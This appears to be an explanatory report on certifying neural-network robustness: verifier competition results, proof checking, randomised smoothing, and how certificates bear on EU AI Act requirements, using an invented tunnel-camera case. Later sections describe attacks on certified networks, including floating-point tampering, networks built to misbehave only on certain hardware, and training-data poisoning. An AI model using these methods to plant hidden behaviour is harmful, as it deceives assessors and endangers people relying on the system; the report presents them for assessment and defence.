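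Transformers, the design behind most large language models, do not fit this approach. Their attention layers multiply the input by weights that depend on the input, so the output can change by more than any fixed multiple of the change in the input. Researchers have built substitutes that stay within a fixed multiple, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design for images.

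### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The annual competition VNN-COMP is the best public record of what verifiers can do. In 2026 its main track had 3,373 cases in 24 sets, with each case consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The tools ran on rented cloud machines of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 cases (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

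That share is hard to interpret alone, because almost a third of the cases concern one kind of very small network. Results for particular sets are more informative:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per case | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Refuted | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 186 |
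| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 18 |

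The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved all 18 cases for the largest network, but only 123 of 200 for transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. The number of undecided units matters more, and it depends on the perturbation set. In some of the cases for the largest network, only one pixel could change. No tool proved anything about the traffic-sign networks, which round their internal values to plus or minus one, so a tiny change in the input can make a value jump.

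These shares are also not certified accuracies, because the organisers use cases that teams propose, and for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet the proposing team removed images that plain CROWN could verify. A simple entry called SuperSimple, which runs an attack and then α-CROWN without any splitting, proved 544 properties in the main track, compared with the winner's 1,982. The difference indicates how much the winner's additional techniques contribute.

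Verifiers can now prove properties of small networks quickly. When researchers first verified the collision-avoidance networks, some cases took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 cases within the limit of about two minutes each. Verifiers can also prove properties over an entire input space if it has few dimensions. In one set of 12 problems, the verifier must determine whether a controller's safety condition holds in every state within stated bounds, where each state is described by two to six variables. Three tools solved all 12. A neural network that scores credit applications from 30 numbers is closer in size to these networks than to an image classifier, so its provider could not easily argue that proofs are technically infeasible.

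For the sentence classifier, though, such a proof would cover a range of numerical inputs, not a set of sentences. Another model converts a sentence into the classifier's 30 input numbers. For each sentence, researchers generated rewordings with the same meaning, converted them all and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier found a misclassified point in 61% of the boxes, but such a point need not correspond to any sentence that a person could write. A proof for a box also would not cover a rewording that falls outside it.

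Progress is hard to measure from year to year because the problems change. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 results list 13 tools and 30 sets, including those in a second track. Writing a verifier has become easier. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 cases with no wrong answers, and its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

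### Who checks the verifier?

Verifiers are large programs and can contain bugs. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, including the winner, which had one. Many of these wrong answers were probably invalid counterexamples, which are easy to catch by running the network on them. False proofs are harder to detect because they provide no input to test.

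In the competition, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT may be better at transformers, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The team that proposed the transformer cases had removed those where a strong attack succeeded, so a tool that always answered "proved" would do well on them. Ladner and colleagues include another set of problems with hidden counterexamples to expose such errors, but it uses different networks.

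The competition doesn't require evidence for a "proved" answer. SobolBox samples inputs and searches for the worst output, then reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, yet the organisers credited the tool with 204 proofs. An assessor who sees "verified" in a provider's documentation therefore needs to know which tool produced the answer and how.

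A better solution is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program, a proof checker, can confirm it. For the second case of the split above, the proof fits in three lines. Write h for the value of the first unit, and suppose that the output were not positive. Then:

- h − (a + b) + 0.21 ≤ 0, because the output is not positive
- (a − b) − h ≤ 0, because a ReLU is never less than its input
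- b − 0.1 ≤ 0, because b is at most 0.1

Adding the first two lines and twice the third cancels every variable and leaves 0.01 ≤ 0, which is false. The verifier only has to record the multipliers 1, 1 and 2. The checker does the addition and does not depend on how the verifier found them. A full proof contains one such list for every case, plus a check that the cases cover every possibility.

This takes a lot of computation for large networks because there are so many cases. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the proofs take up a lot of memory, and verifiers have to switch off some of their shortcuts because the proof format doesn't support them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) removes proof steps that the final argument doesn't need. Its best method made proofs 37% to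 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer.

The checker has to be trustworthy too. The verifier Marabou has a built-in checker, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that this checker uses the same kind of rounded arithmetic as ordinary software. Researchers have since written a checker in a language that let them prove it correct, which *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls the first of its kind for neural networks. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a logic solver and produces proofs in an existing standard format, so a checker from outside the project can confirm them. It produced valid proofs in the vast majority of tests.

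Another route is to prove the method correct once, instead of checking each result. *TorchLean* (2026) does this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. It contains a proof that interval bounds are sound, and a version of CROWN, but its developers are still working on slope adjustment and case splitting, which make α,β-CROWN powerful. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) likewise leaves importing verifiers' proofs into such languages to future work.

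Only a few verifiers currently produce proofs that others can check, and VNN-COMP's organisers describe making such proofs compulsory as a longer-term goal. Meanwhile, an assessor could run a second verifier on the same network. Agreement between the two would be reassuring, but less so if they share methods or code, as SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN do.

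## How can robustness be certified by adding random noise?

Verifiers have to work through a network unit by unit, and they often run out of time on large networks. Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It runs the model on many noisy copies of an input, takes the majority answer and derives a certificate from the size of the majority. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the exact guarantee for Gaussian noise, whose values follow a bell curve, after two earlier papers had proved weaker versions.

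### How a majority becomes a radius

Researchers call the original model the base classifier and the majority vote the smoothed classifier. To certify one answer of the smoothed classifier, a tool takes these steps:

1. It makes noisy copies of the input by adding an independent random number, with standard deviation s, to every value.
2. It runs the base classifier on 100 copies and notes the most common class.
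3. It runs the base classifier on 100,000 new copies and counts how often that class comes up. The copies have to be new because the class may have won the first round by luck.
4. From the count, it calculates p, a lower bound on the probability of that class, using the exact binomial method.
5. If p is above one half, it certifies the class for every input within a straight-line (Euclidean) distance of R = s × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

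Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It turns 0.5 into 0, 0.84 into about 1 and 0.99 into about 2.33. Suppose s is 0.5 and the base classifier labels 99,100 of the 100,000 copies "car". Then p is just above 0.99, and the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The proof rests on how much the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap. Moving the input by a distance D moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by D. If D is small compared with s, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so a class that fills 99% of the old cloud must still fill much of the new one. The tool knows only p, so it has to assume the least favourable base classifier that fits. Cohen and colleagues show that this classifier has a straight boundary at right angles to the movement. It gives the other class the 1% of the cloud that lies furthest in the direction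 of the movement, because those points gain the most probability when the cloud moves. The original class then keeps a share of:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/s)

Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, the class still has 63% of the cloud after a move of 1. Its share falls to half after a move of about 1.16, where the certificate ends.

A linear classifier has a straight boundary, so its certificate is exact. For example, the small classifier with the score 2a − b + 0.5 gives 1.5 at the point (1, 1). Noise with s = 0.5 shifts that score by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.12, so about 91% of noisy copies get the answer "yes". The formula converts this into a radius of 0.67, the same as the direct calculation.

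Other smoothed classifiers may be much more robust than their certificates indicate, but no formula that uses only p can certify a larger radius. A tool can do better if it also estimates the probability of the runner-up class. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that, in problems with many classes, this can produce a certificate even when p is below one half. If the top class has 45% and the runner-up 20%, the radius at s = 0.5 is about 0.18, whereas a method that uses only p would abstain.

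### Samples, errors and abstentions

Even if every copy gets the same class, the tool cannot conclude that p is 1. With n copies and 99.9% confidence, the highest value it can justify is 0.001^(1/n), which limits the radius:

| Noisy copies, all with the same class | Largest radius at s = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

A radius of 2.5 would take about 24 million copies. The original paper's main results table mistakenly pairs a radius of 2 with s = 0.5, which the cap makes impossible with 100,000 copies. The appendix gives the figure for s = 1.

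The 99.9% refers to the random draw of the noise. In at most one run in a thousand, an unusually lucky count leads the tool to certify too large a radius. If the certificate is right, no change within the radius alters the smoothed classifier's answer, so the 99.9% doesn't mean that one attack in a thousand succeeds. Across 50,000 certificates, up to 50 could be wrong on average.

A provider can lower this risk with little reduction in the radius. In the example with 99,100 copies, cutting the error probability to one in a million shrinks the radius only from 1.16 to 1.15. But, as with failure counts, rerunning the tool until the result is good enough invalidates the stated error probability.

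Classifying 100,000 noisy copies of every input is usually too slow once a system is in use. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph, but only 0.15 seconds to predict its class from 100 copies. With 100 copies, the classifier abstains when the majority is too narrow to identify the winning class reliably. If only two classes receive votes, the winner needs at least 67 of the 100. At s = 0.25, the classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions with 100 copies were on images that the smoothed classifier would have got wrong.

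An attacker can make the classifier abstain. In the "car" example, a change of 1.1 lies within the certified radius, but it could reduce the majority from 99% to 55%, and a vote of 100 copies would then nearly always abstain. The certificate rules out a confident wrong answer in almost every case, but it doesn't guarantee an answer. The noise also has to be unpredictable. If a product used the same 100 noise patterns every time, an attacker who knew them could tailor a change to those copies, and the theorem would not apply.

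### What a Euclidean radius covers

A radius of 1 is a very small change to a photograph. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing them all by the same amount moves the image by about 388 times that amount, the square root of 150,528. If every value may change, a radius of 1 therefore guarantees robustness only to changes of about 0.66/255 per value, or two-thirds of one brightness level. The same radius would allow a single value to change across its whole range, or 1,000 values to change by eight levels each.

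Many ordinary disturbances are far larger. Adding 0.01 to every value, which brightens the picture by 1% of the range, moves it by 3.9. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each value by half the range moves the picture by 43. RobustBench tests ImageNet models against changes of up to 4/255 to every value, and a certificate covering all of these changes would need a radius of 6.1.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves a result for a large class of noise distributions. If the limit on changes applies to each input value separately, the largest change smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of values. Gaussian noise already achieves that rate, so choosing another distribution from the class can't improve it.

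### The record on ImageNet

Noise with s = 0.5 moves a 224 by 224 photograph by about 194, more than 160 times the certified radius of 1.16. A model trained only on clean photographs does badly on noisy copies, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on noisy photographs. At a radius of 0.5, they reached a certified accuracy of 49%. Better training methods had raised this to 57% by 2020.

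Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead removed the noise from each copy before classifying it. They did this in a single step with an existing diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures, and then used an existing classifier, with no retraining. The proof still holds because it assumes nothing about the base classifier, so a denoiser followed by a classifier can serve as one. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose to 71.1%. Running the diffusion model for its usual many steps worked less well because it added details that were not in the original photograph.

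This accuracy takes a lot of computation, since every copy goes through a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to do both jobs. On the same graphics card, they measured 3 minutes 52 seconds per certificate for the diffusion method with 10,000 copies, even with a smaller classifier than the original, and 6 seconds for their own basic network.

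In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) kept the separate denoiser. To prepare the classifier for the denoiser's mistakes, they searched for noise that the denoiser handled badly and trained the classifier on the resulting images.

| Method | Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Time per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
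| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 1 min 50 s |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 1 min 50 s |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 0.5 | 71.1% | 82.8% | About 4 min |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 1.0 | 54.3% | 77.1% | About 4 min |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025, larger network | 0.5 | 64.0% | Up to 77.4% | 1 min 41 s |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025, larger network | 1.0 | 51.2% | Up to 77.4% | 1 min 41 s |
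| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 0.5 | 74% | 79% | Probably about 4 min |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 1.0 | 64% | 79% | Probably about 4 min |

The time for the last method is an estimate, based on the 2022 method, which uses the same denoiser and number of copies. At the measured rates, a prediction from 100 copies would take much less time, about 2.3 seconds with the diffusion method and about 0.1 seconds with Lei and colleagues' larger network. Their 77.4% is the best ordinary accuracy at any noise level, so the classifier used for the result at a radius of 1 probably has lower ordinary accuracy.

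The 74% and 64% are the highest figures in the table, but they come from only 100 test images. For 74 successes out of 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 64% to 82%, which includes the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000 images. The apparent progress since 2022 at a radius of 0.5 could therefore be chance. The gain of almost ten percentage points at a radius of 1 is also uncertain.

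Some 2026 research instead tries to reduce the computation that certification requires. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with the 2019 method takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics card, and proposes estimating the radius with a separate model. Such an estimate is not necessarily a certificate. In *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), a similar shortcut overestimated the radius for about a fifth of test images. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) offers substitutes that need less computation but have "marginal" guarantees, which hold on average over inputs rather than for each one. A provider that lists such results as certified accuracy should disclose that they rest on estimates or marginal guarantees.

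Papers also report the average certified radius, which is easy to misread. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proved that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. A model that labels every picture a cat is perfectly stable, so it gets an enormous radius on the pictures that really are cats, which raises its average. The paper also found that existing training methods raised the average while making models less robust on difficult images. Certified accuracy at a stated radius avoids the first problem, because an image with an enormous radius counts no more than one that just reaches the stated radius.

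### More noise and more dimensions

The radius is proportional to s, but raising s adds noise that makes the input harder to recognise. With Carlini and colleagues' method, ordinary accuracy on ImageNet was 82.8% at s = 0.25, 77.1% at 0.5 and 60.0% at 1, whereas the underlying classifier gets 88.6% of clean images right.

Too much noise can stop the smoothed classifier from ever predicting a class. Suppose a model with one input answers "yes" only between −1 and 1. At the centre of that range, the certified radius is about 0.85 for s = 0.5 and 0.48 for s = 1. At s = 1.5, fewer than half of the noisy copies stay in the range, so the smoothed classifier never answers "yes". *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses this effect and shows that, for a class confined to a bounded region, the largest possible radius falls as the number of dimensions grows. A class that occupies a narrow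 region, such as a rare disease with a specific appearance, could therefore disappear from the predictions while overall accuracy still looks acceptable.

One option is to choose the noise level separately for each input. This is risky because an attacker might change the input so that it receives a different level. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) proved in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the guarantee still holds if the noise level is constant throughout the certified region. They use a second smoothed classifier to choose the level and certify that it stays constant, which makes certification about 60% slower. On ImageNet, their system certified 17% of images at a radius of 2, while a classifier with the noise level fixed at 0.5 certified none. At radii of 0.5 and 1, however, their system certified about four percentage points fewer images than the fixed-noise classifier.

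The effect of dimension itself is less clear than the phrase "curse of dimensionality" suggests. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper limit on the radius that has the square root of the number of values in its denominator. But the numerator contains the typical length of the noise, which also grows with that square root when s is fixed. For Gaussian noise the two roughly cancel, leaving a limit of about 5s in any high dimension.

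Cohen and colleagues also argue that larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels into one halves the standard deviation of the noise, so an image with twice the height and width can tolerate twice the noise, and its certified radius doubles. A radius of 1 for a 56 by 56 image becomes 4 at 224 by 224. If every value may change, however, both radii allow the same change of about 2.6/255 per value. Higher resolution therefore need not weaken the per-value guarantee, but this argument doesn't show that it strengthens it.

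Other methods reduce the number of dimensions before adding noise. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality* splits an image into two smaller ones and smooths each. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) first removes directions in which the data hardly vary, so an attacker can't use them. This works best if those directions contain nothing the classifier needs.

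### Smoothing and network analysis compared

Converting the limits on each value into distances makes the results comparable. In the table, ordinary accuracy is in brackets. A smoothing certificate for a larger distance also covers smaller ones, so some of the smoothing figures are minimums.

| Images and allowed change | Smoothing | Network analysis or Lipschitz design |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 to each value | At least 65.5% (91.2%) | 66.04% (83.54%) |
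| CIFAR-10, 8/255 to each value | At least 8.8% (70.5%) | 35.49% (57.19%) |
| ImageNet, distance of 36/255 | At least 71.1% (82.8%) | 41.2% (57.0%) |
| ImageNet, distance of 1 | 54.3% (77.1%) | 22.4% (41.0%) |

The smoothing figures come from Carlini and colleagues, except for the 8.8%, which is the best result at a radius of 1.75 in Sun and colleagues' comparison. For the smaller change to CIFAR-10 images, smoothing certifies about as many images as training for interval bounds and loses much less ordinary accuracy, partly because its classifier was trained on a larger set of images. For the larger change, training for interval bounds does far better. On ImageNet, smoothing does much better at both distances.

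Smoothing is no longer the only certified defence feasible on ImageNet, though Cohen and colleagues could say it was in 2019. The right-hand column shows ImageNet results from Hu and colleagues, who use a different method. Their certificates need only one run per input, whereas smoothing needs thousands, and they can't be wrong because of an unlucky random sample.

Smoothing is practical when the provider has bought the model from someone else, because it only requires running the model, not access to its weights or a particular architecture. If a denoiser processes the noisy inputs first, the provider doesn't have to retrain the model either.

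But the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, including its denoiser and noise level, and gives no guarantee for the original model. Carlini and colleagues note that modern classifiers often have an accuracy close to 0% under attacks within a distance of 0.5. A provider that certified the smoothed version but sold the original to save computing time could report a certified accuracy of 71% for a product with almost no robustness to attack.

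## Does a proved guarantee show what the law asks for?

A robustness certificate covers one model and a stated set of inputs, but a provider has to show that the whole system is accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose throughout its life.

Suppose a company sells cameras that detect stopped vehicles in road tunnels. A 2004 EU directive requires automatic detection of such incidents in tunnels on the main European road network that are over 500 metres long and have a control centre. Annex III of the AI Act lists safety components in the management of road traffic, so the product would probably be high-risk, and the company would assess it itself.

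### The tunnel file

Each camera watches a marked stretch of lane and takes five pictures a second. A neural network labels each picture "vehicle" or "empty". A separate rule raises the alarm when the network has labelled at least 40 of the last 50 pictures "vehicle". The company, the product and all the numbers about them are invented.

| Step | What the file contains | What the certificate leaves open |
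|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Resilience to errors, faults and attacks (Article 15(4) and (5)) | Everything outside the network |
| Property | The label on a picture stays the same | Whether the alarm sounds when a vehicle stops |
| Perturbation set | Every pixel may change by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 | Haze, glare, camera movement and stickers |
| Threshold | Certified accuracy of at least 80%, set before the test | Whether 80% is enough |
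| Method | Training with interval bounds, then a complete verifier | Whether the proofs hold on the camera's own chip |
| Result | 81% of 2,000 test pictures | The other 19%, and all pictures outside the test |
| Residual risk | The company accepts it because staff also watch the screens | How often staff notice what the network misses |
| Monitoring after sale | Staff check 200 random pictures a month | Whether the test pictures still resemble the tunnel |

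### From a steady label to a timely alarm

The certificate covers one picture at a time, whereas the control room needs an alarm within about ten seconds. The certificate is stricter than necessary, because the alarm rule tolerates ten wrong labels out of 50. It also proves too little. A reflection that hides a dark car in one picture will probably hide it in the next 49, so errors come in runs. In dense traffic, a stream of moving vehicles could also occupy the stretch in 40 pictures out of 50 and cause a false alarm, even if every label was correct.

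Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, had to bridge a similar gap for small networks that steer a simulated car. Their verifier limits how far the steering command can drift. The safety requirement, however, is that the car stays in its lane, with 0.668 metres to spare on each side. They connect the two with a standard model of vehicle motion:

sideways drift = v² × T² × steering error / (2 × L)

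Here v is the speed (8.94 metres per second), L the distance between the axles (about 3 metres) and T the time for which the error lasts. This limits the steering error to 0.84 degrees. But T is an estimate that Ghalan and colleagues fitted to driving on one simulated road, and their figures imply about 1.85 seconds. If errors lasted twice as long on another road, the limit would have to be four times stricter. The proof about the network would still hold, but it would no longer show that the car stays in its lane.

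### Haze, glare and a loose bracket

The certified limit of two brightness levels is less than 1% of the range. If exhaust haze with a brightness of 180 blocks 10% of the light from a dark road surface at level 50 and replaces that light with its own, the surface's brightness rises to 63, a change more than six times the limit. Headlight glare can change the brightness far more.

The company could raise the limit to 13 levels, but the perturbation set would then include every speckled pattern of that strength, most of which no camera would ever produce. The network would have to withstand all of them, and certified accuracy would drop sharply. Ghalan and colleagues therefore use a much narrower set. They render the same scene from the same position in clear conditions and in fog, at night or in low sun, and verify every blend of the two pictures:

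picture(s) = clear + s × (fog − clear), for every s from 0 to 1

The verifier now has one unknown, s, instead of thousands of pixel values. On one road, a calculation of this kind covered 133 camera positions in minutes. It also showed that one network steered worst at an intermediate strength, which checking only the rendered conditions would have missed.

The main weakness is still how realistically the weather is modelled. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard fog formula. Its fog matched the simulator's fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the simulated fog. They left out rain because the simulator renders it with a random element that changes over time.

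Blending a clear picture evenly with a dense-fog picture also doesn't quite reproduce medium fog. In the usual formula, contrast falls exponentially with distance, so dense fog that leaves 80% of a car's contrast at 10 metres leaves 11% at 100 metres. The blend leaves 90% at 10 metres and 55% at 100 metres, whereas fog that left 90% at 10 metres would leave only 35% at 100 metres. A proof over the blend may therefore cover distant cars that are easier to see than they would be in real fog.

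Ghalan and colleagues needed a simulator because a real car can't drive past the same point twice in exactly the same position. A tunnel company's camera is fixed, so the company could instead photograph a parked car during a night closure, release artificial smoke and photograph the car again.

A camera moves if its bracket works loose, and a turn of one degree shifts its view at 100 metres by about 1.75 metres, or half a lane. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) calculate limits on how much each pixel can change when a camera moves relative to a flat surface, such as a road or a sign, and pass these limits to a verifier. For a network that detects whether a runway is visible, they certified 16% of test images against shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% against rotations of one degree. For a set of traffic-sign networks, they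 certified none of 100 images against rotations of up to 5 degrees or shifts of up to a metre, although the verifier ran out of time in 178 of the 600 cases. The runway network had no robustness training, so developers could probably achieve better figures.

Rotations of the flat picture itself are easier to certify. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) certified 65 of 100 CIFAR-10 images against every rotation of up to 10 degrees in either direction. The network classified 74 of the 100 correctly without any rotation. Their fastest setting took 1.9 seconds per image, compared with about 40 minutes for an earlier tool. On TinyImageNet, they certified 18% of images against rotations of up to 5 degrees. The method does not yet cover object detection, in which a network also has to locate the object.

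### Stickers

A sticker on the camera's glass cover, or on a vehicle, also exceeds a limit of two levels per pixel. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence called PatchCleanser, which blacks out parts of the picture. It uses 36 overlapping squares, arranged so that at least one of them completely hides any sticker of the stated size.

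To certify a picture, the tool runs the network on 666 versions of it, made by covering the picture with each square alone and with every pair of squares. If the network labels them all correctly, no sticker of that size can change the final answer. Whatever the sticker looks like, one square hides it and leaves the same picture as if the sticker had never been there. If the network gives a wrong label when another square leaves the sticker visible, adding the square that hides the sticker restores the right label, and the defence rejects the wrong one because it changed.

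An ordinarily trained network had a certified accuracy of only 4.8% against stickers that covered 2.4% of a traffic-sign picture. A black square over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Training the network on pictures with black squares raised its certified accuracy to 60.0%.

The tunnel company could not simply copy this. Each square covers almost 9% of the picture, and a motorcycle at the far end of the stretch may be smaller than that. A network cannot recognise a motorcycle hidden behind a black square, however it is trained. The company would also have to guess the sticker's shape and size in advance. *CertMask* (2025) tests squares covering between 0.4% and 3% of the picture, and *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) objects that masking defences usually depend on knowing a patch's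 shape and size.

### From test pictures to the tunnel

The company's headline result of 81% combines two kinds of picture:

| Test pictures | Right before certified training | Right after it | Right and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with a vehicle | 980 | 930 | 780 |
| 1,000 of an empty lane | 980 | 950 | 840 |
| All 2,000 | 1,960 (98%) | 1,880 (94%) | 1,620 (81%) |

The system passes the 80% threshold only because empty lanes are easier. For pictures with a vehicle, which matter most for safety, certified accuracy is 78%.

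The 1,620 proofs cover only pictures in the sample, so applying the result to new pictures from the tunnel requires statistics, as with failure counts. Even if the company drew its pictures independently and at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 83%, so the true figure could be below the threshold. The result is also weak evidence about conditions missing from the sample. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, found that the average radius certified by randomised smoothing fell by up to 54% when CIFAR-10 images had fog, frost, snow or altered brightness and contrast.

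The file also has to account for the 380 pictures without a correct, certified answer. The network got 120 of them wrong. Suppose the verifier found a damaging change for 180 of the other 260 and ran out of time on the remaining 80. The 180 are known weaknesses, which belong in the risk management that Article 9 requires, while the 80 are unresolved. If the company reports only the 81%, it leaves out 180 counterexamples that it already has.

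Some researchers try to cover the conditions themselves instead of only pictures close to the test pictures. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes modelling the environment as the main obstacle. It replaces the camera with a generative model and analyses that model together with the rest of the system. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) likewise builds generative models of real-world changes into the property to be proved. Such a proof covers every picture the generator can produce, but it doesn't cover a flooded lane if the generator can't produce one.

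*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) estimates how likely the network is to give each answer in each situation, then calculates the probability that the whole system stays safe, instead of guaranteeing anything about individual pictures. That probability is closer to what a tunnel operator wants to know, but it is only as reliable as the estimates.

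### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

Certified training raised the number of missed vehicles in the tunnel file from 20 to 70 per 1,000 pictures. These figures are invented but not extreme. In the traffic-sign study by Saxena and colleagues, the ordinary network without the defence got 0.8% of clean pictures wrong, while the network with the best certified accuracy got 6.3% wrong with the defence on.

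This is also a legal problem, because Article 15(1) requires both accuracy and robustness. The company would have to declare the lower accuracy in its instructions for use. It would also have to explain why protection against faint pixel changes, which may never matter in a tunnel, justifies 50 more misses per 1,000 pictures, and on these figures that would be difficult.

One solution is to run both networks and treat the lane as occupied if either reports a vehicle. This combination misses a vehicle only when both networks do, so it misses at most 20 per 1,000. It also keeps the guarantee for the 780 certified pictures of vehicles, since the certified network reports a vehicle in each of them under every allowed change. However, the combination raises more false alarms. Up to 70 of the 1,000 empty-lane pictures could be labelled "vehicle", compared with 20 for the ordinary network alone,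 and the certificates for empty lanes no longer apply. But missing a stopped vehicle is usually worse than a false alarm, and Article 15(4) expressly allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy.

### When the chip rounds differently

Most verifiers model networks in exact arithmetic, but the camera's chip rounds almost every result. Jia and Rinard (2020) exploited this difference in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They dimmed an image until a complete verifier could only just certify it. They then made tiny random changes to a nearby image within the perturbation set until ordinary software gave it a different label, even though the verifier had ruled out any such image.

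In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) looked for errors at the edge of the certified radius. They found them in up to 23% of cases for a linear classifier of handwritten digits and up to 15% for a neural network. In these figures, the measured size of the change was also subject to rounding. Under a stricter measurement, the attack worked less often but still sometimes succeeded.

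Accidental rounding errors seem to matter little at normal radii. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched around the certified test images of three ordinarily trained networks and found no counterexample to a certificate at the standard radius. False certificates existed for other inputs, but only at radii of about two millionths or less.

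Deliberate tampering is more serious. Murray added a huge constant to the values in one layer and cancelled it in the next. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, so the certificates stay the same. In floating-point arithmetic it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. The tampered CIFAR-10 network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but the search refuted 370 of its certificates, or 7.9%.

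Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently depending on the hardware and software that run them. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 in single precision, a common number format that can't store the intermediate result exactly, but 1 in double precision. A dishonest supplier could use such a difference to turn on harmful behaviour only on the customer's chip. Szász and colleagues used such networks to mislead every verifier they tested.

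Remedies exist for many cases. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic that always rounds outwards. Murray adds a separate allowance for rounding in the network, and few certificates were lost as a result on all but one of the models tested. But Szász and colleagues know of no method that is sound when the order of operations varies at random, as it can on parallel hardware. Rounding is a minor concern if the tunnel company trained its own network, but if it bought the network from a supplier it has no reason to trust, the proofs need to account for how the chip does arithmetic.

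### Poisoned data and stolen information

A certificate covers how the trained network behaves, but not how it was trained. If someone slipped pictures into the training data so that the network ignores white vans, the company could correctly prove that the network will keep ignoring them when the picture changes slightly. Article 15(5) lists data poisoning and confidentiality attacks as well as adversarial examples, so the file needs separate evidence about the first two.

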